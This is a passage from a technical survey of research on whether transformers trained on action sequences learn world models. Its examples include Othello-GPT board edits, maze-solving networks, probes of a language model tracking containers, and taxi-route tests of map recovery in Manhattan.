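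Núñez-Molina and colleagues describe their task as equivalent to next-token prediction, since a network that classifies every sequence correctly can also be used to identify which actions can come next. The equivalence holds for the set of possible actions, but ordinary training data contains no actions labelled as impossible. If the recorded agent chose at random among all possible actions, a perfect next-token predictor could still be used to identify the set, because only impossible actions would have probability zero. If the agent never chose some possible actions, the predictor couldn't distinguish them from impossible ones.

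The test actions are a bigger departure because they train the network directly on the state. Although the network reads only actions, a label showing whether the test for "hand empty" is possible also shows whether the hand is empty. The test actions made extraction possible and also improved accuracy. With eight blocks and 100 initial states, the stick-breaking transformer's accuracy on test sequences was 87.1% without test actions and 98.5% with them. Like the three-step target in the coloured rooms, test actions reward the network for keeping facts that it may not need to predict the next ordinary token. The small STRIPS Transformer experiments of 2025 did not use such labels, so they are better evidence that a transformer can learn the hidden effects from possible and impossible actions alone.

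Even with this help, the STRIPS results are stronger evidence about transitions than the maps of coloured rooms. The network gets no observation showing what an action did, so the effects in the extracted model must come from what the network learned. Other researchers reconstructed a street map from the routes a taxi model generated, and that map must also come from what the model learned. One theorem shows how to calculate the transition function from an agent's choices between goals alone.

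The extracted STRIPS models also cover states that the training data doesn't. Eight blocks can form 394,353 arrangements of stacks, and the lists for 128 actions cover all of them because an action adds and deletes the same atoms in every state where it can be applied. Some of this generalisation comes from the notation, which can't express an action whose effects vary with the state. In the nine-cell grid, E leads from 1 to 2 but from 4 to 5, so STRIPS would need a separate action for each starting cell. If one of those actions were withheld, there would be no evidence of its effects, and STRIPS would provide no way to infer them from the other actions.

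## Editing the internal state of Othello and maze models

Researchers have edited the state represented inside transformers trained on board games and mazes, then checked whether the predictions changed to match. These interventions can show whether a network's predictions depend on the represented state, while probes can only decode it.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known edits of this kind were to a network trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and all trapped discs change colour. For example, if A4 is empty, B4 and C4 are white, and D4 is black, Black can play A4 to turn B4 and C4 black. If C4 were already black, the same move would flip only B4. The effect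 of a move therefore depends on the rest of the board, unlike in Connect Four, where a move adds one disc and changes nothing else.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from the moves so far. Its input contained only the names of squares, with no boards or colours. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. A version trained on human championship games made illegal predictions 5.2% of the time. To test whether the network had memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

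Linear probes that classified squares as black, white or empty had an error of at least 20%, not much better than the 27% on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer had an error of 1.7%, compared with 25% on the untrained network.

To flip a disc in the network's representation, Li and colleagues used gradient descent to adjust the activation at the latest move until the probe classified the disc as the other colour. They repeated the edit after each subsequent layer, through to the last, because later layers could still use the unedited activations at earlier moves. In one example, the layer after the first edit changed the disc back.

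"Emergent World Representations" tested 1,000 edits that changed the network's internal board to one reachable by legal play and 1,000 that changed it to an unreachable one. If N moves were legal on the new board, the errors were the illegal moves among the network's N most likely moves plus the legal moves left out. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 for reachable boards and from 2.59 to 0.06 for unreachable ones. The result for unreachable boards is more impressive because no sequence of legal moves leads to them, so the training data can't show which moves should follow.

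Li and colleagues also used edits to measure which squares a prediction depended on. In the network trained on random games, these were almost always the squares that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, predictions also depended on many other squares, as one would expect if the network had also learned something about the players' policy.

### A linear code for "mine" and "yours"

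The linear probes had failed because of how the discs were labelled. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probes then reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% when the labels were black and white. A baseline that always predicted a square's most common state at that stage of the game scored 62%.

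A disc that counts as "mine" is black when Black is about to move and white when White is. A probe for black would therefore have to map the same encoding to opposite colours on odd and even moves, which a linear probe can't do. The linear probe's 75% accuracy is about what it would get by identifying empty squares and guessing the colour of the rest. Squares are empty about 53% of the time, and guessing correctly on half of the remaining 47% brings the total to roughly 76%.

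The linear representation also made editing much simpler, because Nanda and colleagues could add a single vector to the activation at each layer instead of running gradient descent. Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors on average and erasing one left 0.02, compared with about 2.7 in both cases without an edit.

Some attention heads read only one player's moves, which is consistent with the network encoding discs by which player owns them. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found such heads even in a one-layer network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them learn the board's layout, with up to 99% accuracy on a measure that needs no labelled boards.

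However, the network doesn't always rely only on its representation of the board to predict moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, all the legal moves increasingly appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. As the board fills up, most empty squares become legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough to predict them. Edits still worked in this phase, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an edit. A successful edit therefore shows that a network uses a representation, but doesn't rule out that it also makes predictions in other ways.

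### What the network has learned about flips

These edits are scored only on whether the model predicts the legal moves on the edited board. Predicting the board after the next move isn't scored, so the edits test whether the model uses a state representation more than whether it has learned the transition function.

But state tracking is better evidence about transitions in Othello than it was for the random walkers, whose position is just the sum of their moves. The colour of an Othello disc depends on every flip since a player placed it, and each flip depended on the board at the time. A network can hardly work out the board in new games without encoding, in some form, how moves change the board.

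Nanda and colleagues found part of this computation. Linear probes could identify the discs that the latest move had flipped, with an F1 score (which penalises both missed flips and false alarms) of up to 97%. When they subtracted the "flipped" direction for one of these discs, the network's predictions largely fitted a board on which the disc had kept its colour, with 0.49 errors compared with 1.69 without the edit. A move changes the board only by adding a disc and flipping others, so these "flipped" directions are the closest thing in Othello-GPT to a represented transition. The network can't be applying such changes one move at a time, though, because it has only eight layers and a game can last 60 moves.

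A 2024 analysis, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, traced how individual neurons contribute to the model's representation of the board. One neuron activates when the latest move was A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It then shifts the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours", which is correct in the example above, where Black has just played A4 and White is about to move. The neuron's activation doesn't depend on the colours of the discs, so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the mistake. Its rule doesn't apply to similar lines elsewhere on the board.

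The network seems to choose legal moves in a similar way. In total, 1,036 patterns of discs can make a move legal. In three of the later layers, the analysis found neurons that detect small groups of these patterns almost perfectly, and together the groups cover 75% of all patterns. The causal evidence is weaker, because switching off such neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of the corresponding move by only 1.5% on average, possibly because several neurons have the same function.

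The analysis concludes that the network probably uses many independent local rules, though it doesn't rule out a more compact algorithm alongside them. One reader of the post replied that a compact algorithm would look much the same if all its steps ran in parallel. An ordinary program that loops over the board also becomes a long series of local checks when it runs.

A set of local rules that produces the right board after every legal move *is* the transition function, just as the table of 36 rows was for the nine-cell grid. The difference between local rules and a general one should appear when training leaves something out. If every line of squares has its own rule, the network needs examples of flips on every line, whereas a general rule could fill the gaps. The test with the missing opening doesn't settle this, because flips on every line still occur in games with the other three openings.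 (Tests that compare different move sequences leading to the same board come later.)

### A causal graph of the moves

Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, looked for structure in a network's attention weights instead of its representation of the board. They used these weights to derive a graph for each game that shows which moves influenced which. In their Othello example, Black's second move is possible only because Black's first move flipped a particular disc, and the graph has an arrow from the first move to the second.

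They take the matrix A of attention weights from one head in the last layer, divide each row by its diagonal entry, and assume that the result equals

(I − G)⁻¹ = I + G + G² + …,

where G(i, j) is the direct influence of move j on move i. Each entry of this sum adds up the influence along all paths. If move 0 influences move 2 with weight 0.5, and move 2 influences move 3 with weight 0.4, the entry for moves 0 and 3 is 0.2 even without a direct arrow between them. Tests of conditional independence can detect this, because moves 0 and 3 become unrelated once you take move 2 into account. A confidence score then measures how clearly the tests separate dependent moves from independent ones.

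Rohekar and colleagues tested the Othello network trained on human games, using new games of random legal moves. Its predictions were 95% legal overall, but only 88% legal after 15 moves. Predictions were more often legal when the confidence score was high. This difference was statistically significant for sequences of 15 to 22 moves, but raw attention weights gave a significant difference at only one length. A chess network showed the same relationship. In a separate experiment, removing the attention heads with the lowest confidence did less damage than removing those with the highest.

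These results link a measurable pattern in attention to obeying the rules. The causal interpretation is harder to accept because it assumes linear influences and independent noise, and uses only the last layer's weights. In an eight-layer network, earlier layers have already mixed information from many moves into every position, so the last layer's weights may not show which moves made others possible. Even a correct graph would describe the effects of flips in a single game rather than the general rule for flipping discs.

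### Mazes with their connections in the prompt

Othello-GPT must store the rules of the game in its weights and work out the state from the moves. Maze-solving transformers instead receive a description of the environment in their prompt. The prompt lists the connections between neighbouring cells in random order, such as (1,2) to (1,3), then gives the start and the target, and the network learns to continue with the shortest path. Each connection is part of the maze's transition function, since it means that a move between those two cells succeeds. Every prompt can contain a different maze, so the network needs to read these transitions from the prompt, and its weights need only contain a general method for using them.

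Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, trained linear probes on the activation at a single token, the marker just before the path begins. In their best network, the probes could reconstruct most of the maze from that activation, and were most accurate after the second layer. Part of that accuracy required no information about the particular maze, because a sixth of the wall positions in a 6 × 6 maze are on the outer edge, where "wall" is always correct. A smaller network, trained only on mazes without forks, had no clear linear code for the walls.

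The best network reached the target in 99% of new 6 × 6 mazes, but only 84% of its paths avoided crossing walls. Ivanitskiy and colleagues used probes to decode the walls from the network's internal state but didn't edit that state, so they couldn't tell whether the paths depended on the decoded walls.

In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) edited internal states in a study of two six-layer networks. The networks, Stan and Terry, solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes. In both, attention heads in the first layer copy information about the two cells of each connection to the semicolon that follows it.

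To isolate connections, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. They found one feature for each connection in Terry. In Stan they found two per connection, a general one that appeared at semicolons and one for the specific connection.

Spies and colleagues added a connection to the represented maze by setting its feature to the highest value they had observed at every semicolon in the prompt. They removed a connection by setting its feature to zero. They counted an edit as successful if the network's path then suited the altered maze. Adding connections generally worked better than removing them, and they suggest that the networks rely more on the presence of a connection than on its absence. Removal may also work less well because the prompt still lists the connection, so later layers can read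 it there.

In Stan, additions worked 35% of the time and removals never did. The failed removals are weak evidence about Stan's representation, because each removal test began with a prompt that had one more connection than usual, and Stan couldn't handle prompts longer than those in training because it learns a separate vector for each position. Adding a connection through an edit doesn't lengthen the prompt, so Stan could sometimes use an extra connection that would have made it fail if it had been in the prompt.

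Unlike the Othello edits, the maze edits change the represented outcome of an action, and the network's route changes accordingly. This is good evidence that a transformer can use an internal representation of transitions, but not that it can learn an environment's transitions from trajectories, because the prompt supplies them. Testing that would require a maze that stays the same throughout training and never appears in the prompt.

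### One map for each action

None of these edits shows whether a network has an internal operation that turns its activation for one state into its activation for the next. This is the condition g(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)) that Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider set out. Yang tests it by fitting a separate map for each action a,

A_a(h) = W_a h + b_a,

where h is the activation before the action and the output should be the activation after it. Such a map, a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector, is called affine. Yang fits the maps on some states or objects and tests them on others. Applying two maps in a row should also give the activation that the network forms after both actions. The withheld cases are missing only from the fitting of the maps. The network itself may well have trained on them, so they aren't held-out transitions in the sense used so far.

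A poor result could mean that the network has no such operation or that the method can't find it. Yang therefore built a control in which the right maps exist. Its states are the 120 orders of five objects (the permutation group S5), and its actions are the ten swaps of two positions. Yang wrote each order as a 5 × 5 table of zeros and ones, added seven numbers for context, and rotated the result into a vector of 64 numbers. Maps fitted on 80 of the orders predicted the results for the other 40 with errors of about 3 × 10⁻⁸ for one action and 5 × 10⁻⁸ for two.

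Yang then distorted the control so that a single affine map per action no longer fitted. When the withheld orders used a different coordinate system, the one-step error rose to 0.81, although a probe could still decode every state. A smooth curvature raised the error to only 0.01. At full strength, the two distortions caused a failed test in 23 of 30 cases, one fewer than the target Yang had set in advance. The method therefore works when the maps exist but can miss a mild departure from them.

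#### A language model that tracks containers

The main experiment uses Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model with 36 layers. The prompts describe containers that are empty or hold one of four colours, and actions that empty or fill them. Yang fitted the maps on some containers and tested them on others, using the activation at the last token of each prompt. The error is the distance between the predicted and actual activations, divided by how far the action moved the activation, so a map that leaves the activation unchanged scores 1.

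At layer 28, a probe identified the container's state 82.9% of the time, compared with 20.8% for a control with random labels. Replacing the activation with one for another state shifted the model's preference towards the new state by 2.33 logits more than a control edit did, which multiplies the odds by about ten. By the usual standards of probing and editing, the model represents and uses the state.

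The maps did much worse. Their one-step error was 0.519, lower than the 0.917 from adding the same average shift every time, but far from exact. Applying two maps in a row gave an error of 0.811, while a single affine map fitted directly to pairs of actions reached 0.443. Even applying only the second map worked better than composing the two, with an error of 0.685. This makes some sense, because filling a container with blue overwrites its previous colour.

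The pattern across layers is also revealing:

| Layer | Error, one action | Error, two actions | Effect of edit (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.299 | 0.542 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 0.347 | 0.726 | 0.00 |
| 28 | 0.519 | 0.811 | 2.33 |
| 36 | 0.549 | – | 4.41 |

The maps fit best in the layers where edits have no effect. The activations there vary along very few dimensions, and at layer 4 a probe could barely identify the state when the last colour mentioned wasn't the current one. The good fit may therefore reflect something simpler than the container's state, though Yang's controls weren't enough to confirm this or rule it out.

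#### Transformers trained on permutations

Yang also trained transformers from scratch on S5 to read a starting order and a series of swaps, then output the final order. The transformers learned the task, but the fitted maps again failed to generalize to new states. The error was 0.260 for starting orders used in the fitting and 0.786 for withheld ones, where always predicting the average activation would give an error of about 1. When Yang composed two maps on withheld orders, the error was 0.835.

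A network could have an internal operation for each swap and still show high error on withheld orders. Suppose it gave each order its own direction, unrelated to the others. Every swap would have an exact linear map that took each direction to the correct new one, and these maps would compose perfectly, but data on 80 orders would contain no information about the other 40. In the control, the tables for all 120 orders span only 17 dimensions, so data on 80 orders are enough to determine what a swap does to the rest. The high error therefore suggests that the networks' representations share too little structure for one set of states to reveal how the others change, as one would expect of a stored table.

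The experiments have other limits, most of which Yang acknowledges. They cover one language model, four of its layers and only the last token, so they could miss an operation that is non-linear or works through attention to earlier tokens. A transformer can also recompute the state from the whole history after each action, as the random-walk networks did, without needing to turn one state's activation into the next. The results are therefore evidence against one simple form of internal transition operation in these networks, but they don't rule out that the networks have the transition function in another form.

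### Does evidence from edits assume its conclusion?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, make the more basic objection that inferring a world model from such edits risks circular reasoning. Researchers edit a network's represented state and conclude that it has a world model if its behaviour changes appropriately. But according to an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, an agent that acts well under enough changes of this kind must already have a causal model of its environment. Richens and colleagues add that probing depends partly on labels from the researchers, so it is unclear whether the world model is in the network, the probe or both.

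The charge of circularity fails because researchers measure whether a network responds consistently rather than assuming that it will. Sometimes it doesn't. For example, Brodjian and colleagues' edits along their probes' directions failed, and Yang's edits at layers 4 and 16 had no detectable effect. If anything, the theorem explains why consistent behaviour would be good evidence.

Li and colleagues trained their Othello probe only to report which discs were on the board, so it contained no information about which moves were legal. When an edit changed a disc, the network's predictions switched to the moves that were legal on the new board. The rule for legal moves must therefore have come from the network rather than the probe.

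The objection is stronger when researchers search for an edit that works. Li and colleagues tried several starting layers and reported the one with the fewest errors. That choice can hardly explain a drop from 2.68 errors to 0.12 over 1,000 cases, but a long search through possible features and strengths could find an edit that controls the output without resembling anything the network normally computes. Testing on new cases would help rule out an edit that worked by luck, but it wouldn't show whether a reliable edit acts through the network's normal computation.

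Richens and colleagues also distinguish representing the state from predicting what actions do, and use the term "world model" only for a model that predicts what actions do. By that definition, even if every edit to Othello-GPT's internal board worked, the edits would be incomplete evidence of a world model. A more direct test would be to edit a disc, add another move to the game and check whether the network's next board includes the flips made possible by the edited disc.

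## Testing whether a taxi-route model's predictions fit one map

Researchers can also look for a transition function without examining the network's internals, by checking whether its predictions after many different histories fit a single set of states and transitions. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with transformers trained on turn-by-turn taxi routes through Manhattan. Nearly every turn the networks predicted was legal, but the researchers concluded that none of the networks had recovered the street map. Later work makes a good case that the best of these networks did learn the map but sometimes loses track of its location.

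### What next-turn accuracy misses

A deterministic finite automaton is in effect a deterministic MDP without rewards, though here it also has a "reject" state for illegal tokens. In the Manhattan automaton, turning into a street that doesn't exist makes the whole route invalid, unlike a bump in the nine-cell grid.

Vafa and colleagues say that a network recovers an automaton if it accepts exactly the legal continuations after every valid sequence. They prove that a network does this if it always gets the set of legal next tokens exactly right. Getting that set nearly right is not enough, as they show with a variant of Connect Four in which play continues until the board is full. The state is the number of discs in each of the seven columns, and a move is illegal only if its column is full.

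Suppose each of a game's seven columns can hold up to 1,000 discs, and a model gives every column a probability of 1/7 whatever the board looks like. A column can have 1,001 heights and is full at only one of them, so the share of boards with no full column is (1000/1001)^7, or 99.3%. On those boards, every move the model predicts is legal. A next-move test would therefore score the model above 99%, although it has no information about the board.

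The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, suggests a better test. It implies that if an automaton has no redundant states, then for any two of its states, some continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other. That continuation may be long. If column 1 holds 997 discs on one board and 998 on another, all seven columns are open on both, but column 1 has room for three more discs only on the first. Vafa and colleagues call the shortest continuations that separate two states their boundary, and they test networks on those continuations.

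### Two tests on one street

In a simple example, a two-way street has four crossings, A, B, C and D, from west to east. A taxi starts at A and heads for D.

The compression test compares two routes that end in the same state. From A, the routes E W E and E E W both end at B, so the same continuations are legal after each. Suppose the network gives both turns of the continuation "E E" a high probability after E W E, but gives the second E only 0.4% after E E W. With a threshold of 1%, the network accepts "E E" after the first route and rejects it after the second, so it fails the test.

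The distinction test compares routes that end in different states, such as B and C. East and west are legal at both, so no single turn separates them. But "E E" is legal only from B, because from C the first E leads to D, where the street ends. A network that treats B and C as the same state would pass every next-turn test at these crossings but fail this one. Recall is the share of continuations legal from only one of the two states that the network accepts only after the route to that state. Precision is the share of continuations the network accepts after only one of the routes that are in fact legal only from that route's end state.

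For Manhattan, a state consists of the taxi's current intersection and its destination intersection. The compression test uses two routes that reach the same state. Vafa and colleagues sample 30 complete continuations from the network after one route, then check the probability the network gives each turn in them after the other route. The pair of routes fails if any turn has a probability below 1%. The distinction test uses continuations of up to five turns that the true map allows from one state but not from another.

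### Three kinds of route

The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and each street is labelled with one of eight compass directions. Each training sequence contains the start, the destination, the turns and an end token. It leaves out the intersections along the way, so the model has to track its position from the start and the turns.

Vafa and colleagues built three training sets. The first contains the shortest path for each of about 2.9 million taxi trips. The second has 31 million "noisy" shortest paths, computed after adding random traffic to the streets. The third has 91 million random walks, with the end of each walk recorded as its destination.

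They also tested detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one as it generated a route, always leaving a way to reach the destination within 100 turns.

| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top prediction is a legal turn | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Linear probe finds the location | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
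| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 75% of turns replaced | 0% | 0% | 74% |

Of the routes the shortest-path network generated for new trips, 97% were the true shortest path. But when each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced with a detour, only 69% of its routes were valid. An average route in its training data has about 38 turns, so about 68% of routes that long should contain no detours at that rate. This suggests that the network seldom recovered from even one detour.

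Random walks cover more of the transition function because they take every street out of an intersection, including those that lead away from the destination. The random-walk network also had far more data than the shortest-path network (4.7 billion tokens against 120 million) and about 17 times as many weights. Size alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because the noisy-path network did no better than the shortest-path network despite having as many weights as the random-walk network and 14 times the shortest-path network's data.

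Even the random-walk network passed the compression test only half the time. It always passed when Vafa and colleagues limited the continuations to a single turn, so its predictions for the two routes being compared diverge only after the first turn. In a separate test, they replaced turns at a 75% rate. The network completed 74% of routes validly when the replacements were random legal turns, and 51% when they were the legal turns it considered least likely.

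### Othello with and without strategy

The same tests gave very different results for the two versions of Othello-GPT, whose internal board representations other researchers had probed and edited. The version trained on random legal games scored 0.98 for compression, 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for distinction recall. The version trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. When 10% of moves were replaced by random legal ones, the first version completed 97% of games without an illegal move, while the second completed 5%.

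The random-game result complements the editing experiments. A network that stored separate predictions for each move order would fail the compression test, so this one must make nearly the same predictions after different move orders that lead to the same board.

### Thresholds and legal turns that nobody takes

Some of the low scores reflect the policy in the training data rather than knowledge of the map. A perfect predictor of shortest paths gives no probability to legal turns that lead away from the destination, much as a championship Othello player ignores most legal moves. The predictor would therefore reject most of the continuations that count towards distinction recall. Its precision would also suffer. If the best turn is N at one intersection and S at another, but N and S are legal at both, the predictor accepts N only at the first, and the test counts that as an error.

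In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) take theoretical results to mean that a model trained on samples can at best be sound, that is, generate only valid sequences but not necessarily all of them. They test chess models only for soundness, by searching for legal games after which the model predicts an illegal move. Detours test much the same thing. Whether the network's chosen turn is legal doesn't depend on a threshold, so the detour results are better evidence against the shortest-path and championship networks than those networks' distinction scores are.

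The choice of threshold matters a good deal for the random-walk network:

| Threshold | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01% | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.0001% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

No threshold gives the network a perfect score on every measure, which is why Vafa and colleagues call their conclusion stable. But at a threshold of 0.01%, the network comes much closer to a perfect score than the headline figure of 0.50 suggests.

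Compression is also a harsh measure, because a network fails on a pair of routes if it fails a single check. If each of the 30 continuations has 30 turns, the network has to pass 900 checks per pair. A network that passed each check independently with probability 99.9% would pass all 900 only 41% of the time.

Similar doubts apply to the paper's best-known result, a set of street maps reconstructed from the networks' routes. The reconstruction algorithm keeps Manhattan's intersections fixed and uses real streets wherever it can. When a route takes a turn that doesn't exist, it adds a false street that fits as many of the following turns as possible. The random-walk network's map was tangled, with some streets marked northwest that ran east and others that would have to pass over neighbouring streets.

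About 20% of the routes used for that map were invalid. To show that isolated errors couldn't explain why the map was so tangled, Vafa and colleagues took a set of valid routes, relabelled one random turn in about 20% of them and ran the algorithm again. The new map was much closer to the real one. But relabelling one turn leaves the rest of the route correct, whereas a network that gets its location wrong may keep predicting turns that fit a different intersection. The control therefore rules out isolated random errors, but not the possibility that the network has a good map and occasionally gets its location wrong.

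### A good map and a lost taxi

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) reached that second conclusion in *World Modeling in Transformers* by examining the activations of the same random-walk network. They computed a vector for each intersection by averaging the network's activations there and subtracting the overall average. At the 18th of 48 layers, these vectors identified the current intersection 99.7% of the time on new routes.

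The network also uses these vectors to choose turns. In 200 test cases, the researchers subtracted the vector for the taxi's intersection and added the vector for a different intersection that was also one turn from the destination. The network then chose the correct turn for the new intersection 93% of the time, compared with 8% after a control edit with random intersections.

Beckmann and colleagues ran two further tests that directly concern the transition function. In the first, they inserted an intersection's vector, gave the network a turn, and measured which of the roughly 4,500 intersection vectors grew most. The correct next intersection's vector grew most for 76.6% of streets and was among the top five for 93.3%. In the second, they fitted a linear map for each direction to predict the next intersection's vector from the current activations. At intersections left out of the fitting,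 these maps identified the correct next intersection 89.2% of the time.

Geography may explain some of the linear maps' success. The vectors encode latitude and longitude, so a linear map could estimate a point one block north and pick the nearest intersection. The insertion test is stronger evidence because the network itself computes the next position. About a quarter of streets fail this test, but it comes close to showing an internal transition operation, which Yang's tests didn't find in the permutation networks.

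The network takes illegal turns despite its good map because the 4,516 vectors lie mostly within 244 dimensions and therefore overlap. When the signal for the true position is weak, the vector for a different intersection can become more active and promote a turn that is legal there but not at the true position. Many of these mix-ups are harmless because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar vectors.

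The signal is weakest when the taxi has made at least 60 turns and is still at least 20 turns from its destination. Such states make up 0.1% of the training distribution but 5.4% of the states on routes like those used to reconstruct the map. Training trips start a median of 9 turns from the destination, compared with 32 for these test trips. Even so, only 8.5% of the test routes contained an illegal turn, and 81% reached the destination.

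The compression failures appear to have a similar cause. In all 146 pairs of routes, including the 94 that failed the test, Beckmann and colleagues could decode the correct shared intersection after both routes. When they moved the destination further away, which lengthened the continuations, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, although both positions remained decodable. So the test seems to detect errors that arise later in the journey more than a failure to recognise that two routes have met.

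As a last check, the researchers kept adding the correct position vector while the network generated routes. Compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69, and the success rate under hostile detours rose from 63% to 72%. Many failures remained, so weak position signals at that layer can't fully explain them.

The original conclusion looks about right for the other two networks. Beckmann and colleagues report that the same linear maps found the next intersection only 23.5% of the time in the shortest-path network and 12.2% in the noisy-path one.

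### Testing what a network reuses

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined how a network learns new tasks. If the network organises histories by state, a little training on a new task that depends only on the state should make it treat all histories with the same state alike. They call their method an inductive-bias probe, after the term for a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others.

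In their simplest environment, an agent starts at the left end of a line with up to five positions and moves left, moves right or stays. The researchers first train a network to predict the next move. They then assign 0 or 1 to each position at random and fine-tune the network on 100 labelled histories. They repeat this with 100 different datasets.

Suppose one labelling assigns 1 to position 4. The histories R R R and R L R R R both end there, so a network that uses the position should give both the same answer, even if neither was among the labelled examples. One score measures how consistently the network gives the same answer to histories with the same state, and the other measures how well its answers separate histories with different states. On both scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

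The scores were high with two positions and declined as the number grew to five, although all the networks still predicted legal moves 100% of the time. The transformer did worse than the recurrent and state-space networks throughout. With five positions, the scores were:

| Network | Same state, same answer | Different states, different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 |
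| Transformer, trained on moves | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| LSTM (a recurrent network), trained on moves | 0.78 | 0.92 |

In Othello, next-token training didn't help the transformer by this measure. It scored 0.70 and 0.62 after training on games, compared with 0.71 and 0.84 for a network that started from random weights.

Vafa and colleagues also found that the networks were more likely to confuse two states if the same moves were legal in both, as with positions 2, 3 and 4 on the line. They propose that next-token training teaches a network just enough about the state to predict which moves are legal. But Beckmann and colleagues found that the random-walk taxi network also had similar representations for such states, even though it had a detailed map, so a network may still distinguish states that it represents similarly.

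A low score also doesn't show that the state is missing. A network might represent position on the line as a single number, right moves minus left moves, as the random-walk networks of Brenner and colleagues did for each axis of their lattice. A labelling such as 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 is then a complicated function of that number, and brief fine-tuning may learn a different function. With more natural tasks, the Othello transformer reused what it had learned. After fine-tuning to report which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, against 75.4% for the network trained from scratch.

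The probe also defines a world model as a grouping of histories into states. It does not directly test whether the network has learned where each action leads.

### Training activations to predict their successors

If next-token training doesn't reliably produce consistent transitions, one can add them to the objective. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, train a small second network g alongside the transformer. It reads the transformer's final activation h_t and the next token x_{t+1}, and predicts the activation that the transformer will produce after reading that token:

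g(h_t, x_{t+1}) ≈ h_{t+1}.

An extra loss penalises the difference. Training treats h_{t+1} as a fixed target, which helps prevent the trivial solution of making all activations the same. The small network isn't needed after training.

Like the next-code target in the coloured rooms, this objective trains the model to meet the condition for an internal transition operation. Teoh and colleagues prove that if both the next-token and next-activation predictions are perfect, h_t is a belief state, meaning it contains everything in the history that matters for predicting the future. This holds because h_t gives the probabilities for the next token, and together with that token it gives the next activation, which gives the probabilities for the token after that, and so on.

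An activation that stored the whole history would also satisfy the theorem, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that two routes to the same intersection will produce the same activation. Whether the method merges equivalent histories has to be tested by experiment, and Teoh and colleagues tested it on the random walks through Manhattan.

| Training objective | Valid routes | Compression | Valid routes, 75% of turns replaced |
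|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 97.0% | 0.65 | 85% |
| Several future tokens | 98.1% | 0.64 | 95% |
| Next token and next activations | 98.7% | 0.71 | 95% |

The activations also became more compact, with an effective dimension of 53 instead of 160. But the improvement in compression is modest, and predicting several future tokens worked just as well on detours. The ordinary network already scored 0.65, well above the 0.50 from 2024. It made six passes through the data instead of one, and its test trips had shortest paths of at most 50 turns, a limit Teoh and colleagues chose so that failures of long-range planning wouldn't count as errors in the map.

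Beckmann and colleagues used their own tests to compare an ordinary network with a next-activation network of the same size. Their linear maps recovered 81.9% of next intersections from the ordinary network and 94.8% from the next-activation network. Compression rose only from 0.52 to 0.56, and success under detours only from 77.5% to 78.5%. The next-activation objective seems to improve the encoding of transitions more than it improves driving.

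*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) trained the network on the shortest-path routes to predict the next eight tokens and to match its own later activations, but this didn't make up for the narrow data. Compression rose from 0.11 to 0.14, and the share of valid routes with 1% detours rose from 69% to 73%.

Teoh and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to track the arrangement of five objects through sequences of 12 rearrangements. The transformer failed on longer sequences. But when they started from its activation after the first token and applied the small network g repeatedly, g tracked the arrangement through 36 steps with more than 95% accuracy. So g, which was learned one step at a time, could be chained well beyond the length of any training sequence. The task has 60 possible arrangements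 and at most 60 rearrangements, which makes at most 3,600 pairs. A million training sequences almost certainly included them all, so this experiment doesn't test g on unseen pairs.

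## Predicting transitions withheld from training

Tests on held-out transitions can distinguish a network that has learned a rule from one that has only memorized the transitions it saw. Detkov and Thomson ran such a test in small artificial worlds. After ordinary training on interleaved trajectories, their networks had learned every transition in the data but almost none of the transitions that the data implied.

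### A world in which right undoes left

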